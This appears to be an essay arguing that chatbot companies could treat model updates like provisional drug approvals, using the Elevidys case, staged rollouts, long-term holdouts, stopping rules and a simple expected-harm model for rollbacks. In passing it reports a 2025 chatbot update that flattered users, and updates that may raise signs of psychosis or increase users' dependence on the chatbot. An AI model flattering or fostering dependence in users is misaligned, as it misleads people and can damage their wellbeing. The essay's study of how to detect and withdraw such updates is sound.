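A regulator may not withdraw an approval even after the confirmatory trial fails. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received accelerated approval in 2023. It then missed the prespecified measure of success in its confirmatory trial. Treated boys improved by only 0.65 points more than boys on placebo on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could have been due to chance. Nothing obliged the FDA to act on this result. Anbil writes that in June 2024 the agency converted the accelerated approval to full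 approval and also allowed the drug for patients who could not walk, against the advice of three review teams. After patients died of liver failure in 2025, the FDA asked the company to halt distribution. Parents campaigned to get the treatment back, and the FDA allowed it again for patients who could walk.

### A provisional release for a model update

A chatbot company could copy the useful parts of this procedure. It would release an update in stages, keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version (a holdout), decide in advance what results would end the release, and have a sound earlier version ready to restore.

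Releasing an update in stages limits how many people it reaches before anyone notices a problem. In the earlier example, an update raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.10%. A test large enough to detect that rise would include about 44 extra people with such signs. If the company released the update to 800 million weekly users, there would be 240,000 extra people with such signs.

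The holdout is for detecting slower effects. To detect a difference in wellbeing of 0.02 standard deviations, the company would need about 39,000 survey responses from each group. If one person in 20 answers, it would have to invite 780,000 people per group, about 0.1% of those 800 million users. It should invite everyone it originally assigned, including people who have since stopped using the chatbot, because the model they were given may be why they stopped.

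A stopping rule has to account for repeated checks. If the company checks the results ten times and reacts to any difference significant at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of a false alarm even when the versions are equally good. Requiring significance at about the 1% level at each check lowers the overall risk to roughly 5%. For rare but serious harms, the company may prefer to accept more false alarms. The rule should also cover missing evidence, perhaps by ending the release if the wellbeing results are not ready by a fixed date. Otherwise the update would stay in place while the study was delayed, as many drugs have stayed on the market while their trials ran late.

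There is little public evidence that companies do all this. OpenAI ran a small A/B test of its April 2025 update, released it in stages and had an earlier version to restore, but in its account it mentions neither a long-term holdout measured on wellbeing nor a stopping rule set before release. The stages were also too short to protect many people, since OpenAI completed the rollout before it recognized the problem.

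In the closest documented example of a wellbeing holdout, Facebook kept some users off a major feed change for six months and then surveyed them. The Copilot team uses its guardrail metrics to decide whether to release an update, not whether to withdraw it later. Chatbot companies may run longer holdouts without publishing them.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Software has two advantages over drugs. A company can restore an old model in about a day, as OpenAI did, while the FDA has needed months or years to remove a drug. A company can also run a confirmatory experiment by assigning versions at random before the general release, while a confirmatory drug trial depends on persuading patients to risk a placebo.

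Quick withdrawal can justify releasing an update that would otherwise be too risky. Suppose again that a good update brings 1 unit of benefit over its lifetime and a bad one does 10 units of harm. If the company detects a share q of bad updates and withdraws them after a fraction d of their lifetime, and harm builds up evenly, the expected harm from a bad update is

H = 10 × (1 − q + qd)

Releasing is then better than blocking if the chance of a bad update is below 1 ÷ (1 + H). The table assumes a lifetime of ten weeks.

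| Bad updates detected | Time until withdrawal | Release if the chance of a bad update is below |
|---|---|---|
| none | never withdrawn | 9% |
| all | 4 days | 64% |
| all | 5 weeks | 17% |
| half | 4 days | 16% |

A fast rollback therefore helps mainly when the company can also recognize a bad update quickly. Users noticed the flattery of April 2025 within days, but they might take months to notice that they were more dependent on a chatbot or were seeing less of their friends. If the company detects only half of its bad updates, restoring the old version within four days raises the acceptable risk from 9% to just 16%.

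Rolling back a model also does not undo what people did on its advice, such as quitting a job or breaking off a friendship. A provisional release becomes harder to end the longer it lasts, and users may resist its withdrawal. Users objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and the company brought it back within days. Like the parents who wanted Elevidys, they had come to value something that others thought should be withdrawn.

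Drug regulators accept weak evidence because patients may die without a new treatment. Most chatbot users already have a working model, so they usually lose little by waiting a few weeks for a new personality. The argument for early release is much stronger when an update corrects dangerous replies about suicide. Patients also have a doctor and a drug label that should explain the uncertainty, whereas a chatbot company can switch hundreds of millions of people to a new model by default.

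If a company releases five major updates a year, a six-month holdout would last through two versions and into a third. If the company gave everyone else each new version as it arrived, the experiment would measure the combined effect of several updates. That could reveal a gradual increase in flattery that separate A/B tests had missed, but it wouldn't show which update to reverse. People kept on the old model can also miss safety improvements, so the company would have to add urgent fixes to both versions.

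The FDA has no power under the drug statute to demand a wellbeing study of an ordinary chatbot update, and it is less clear whether another regulator could demand one. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, but a small decline in users' wellbeing might not count as one, and AI law is changing quickly. Drug companies have often been late finishing studies that a regulator asked for, and a voluntary study would be even easier to abandon. A chatbot company could make its study harder to abandon by publishing the outcome measures, deadline and stopping rule before the release, so that outsiders could tell whether it had kept to them.
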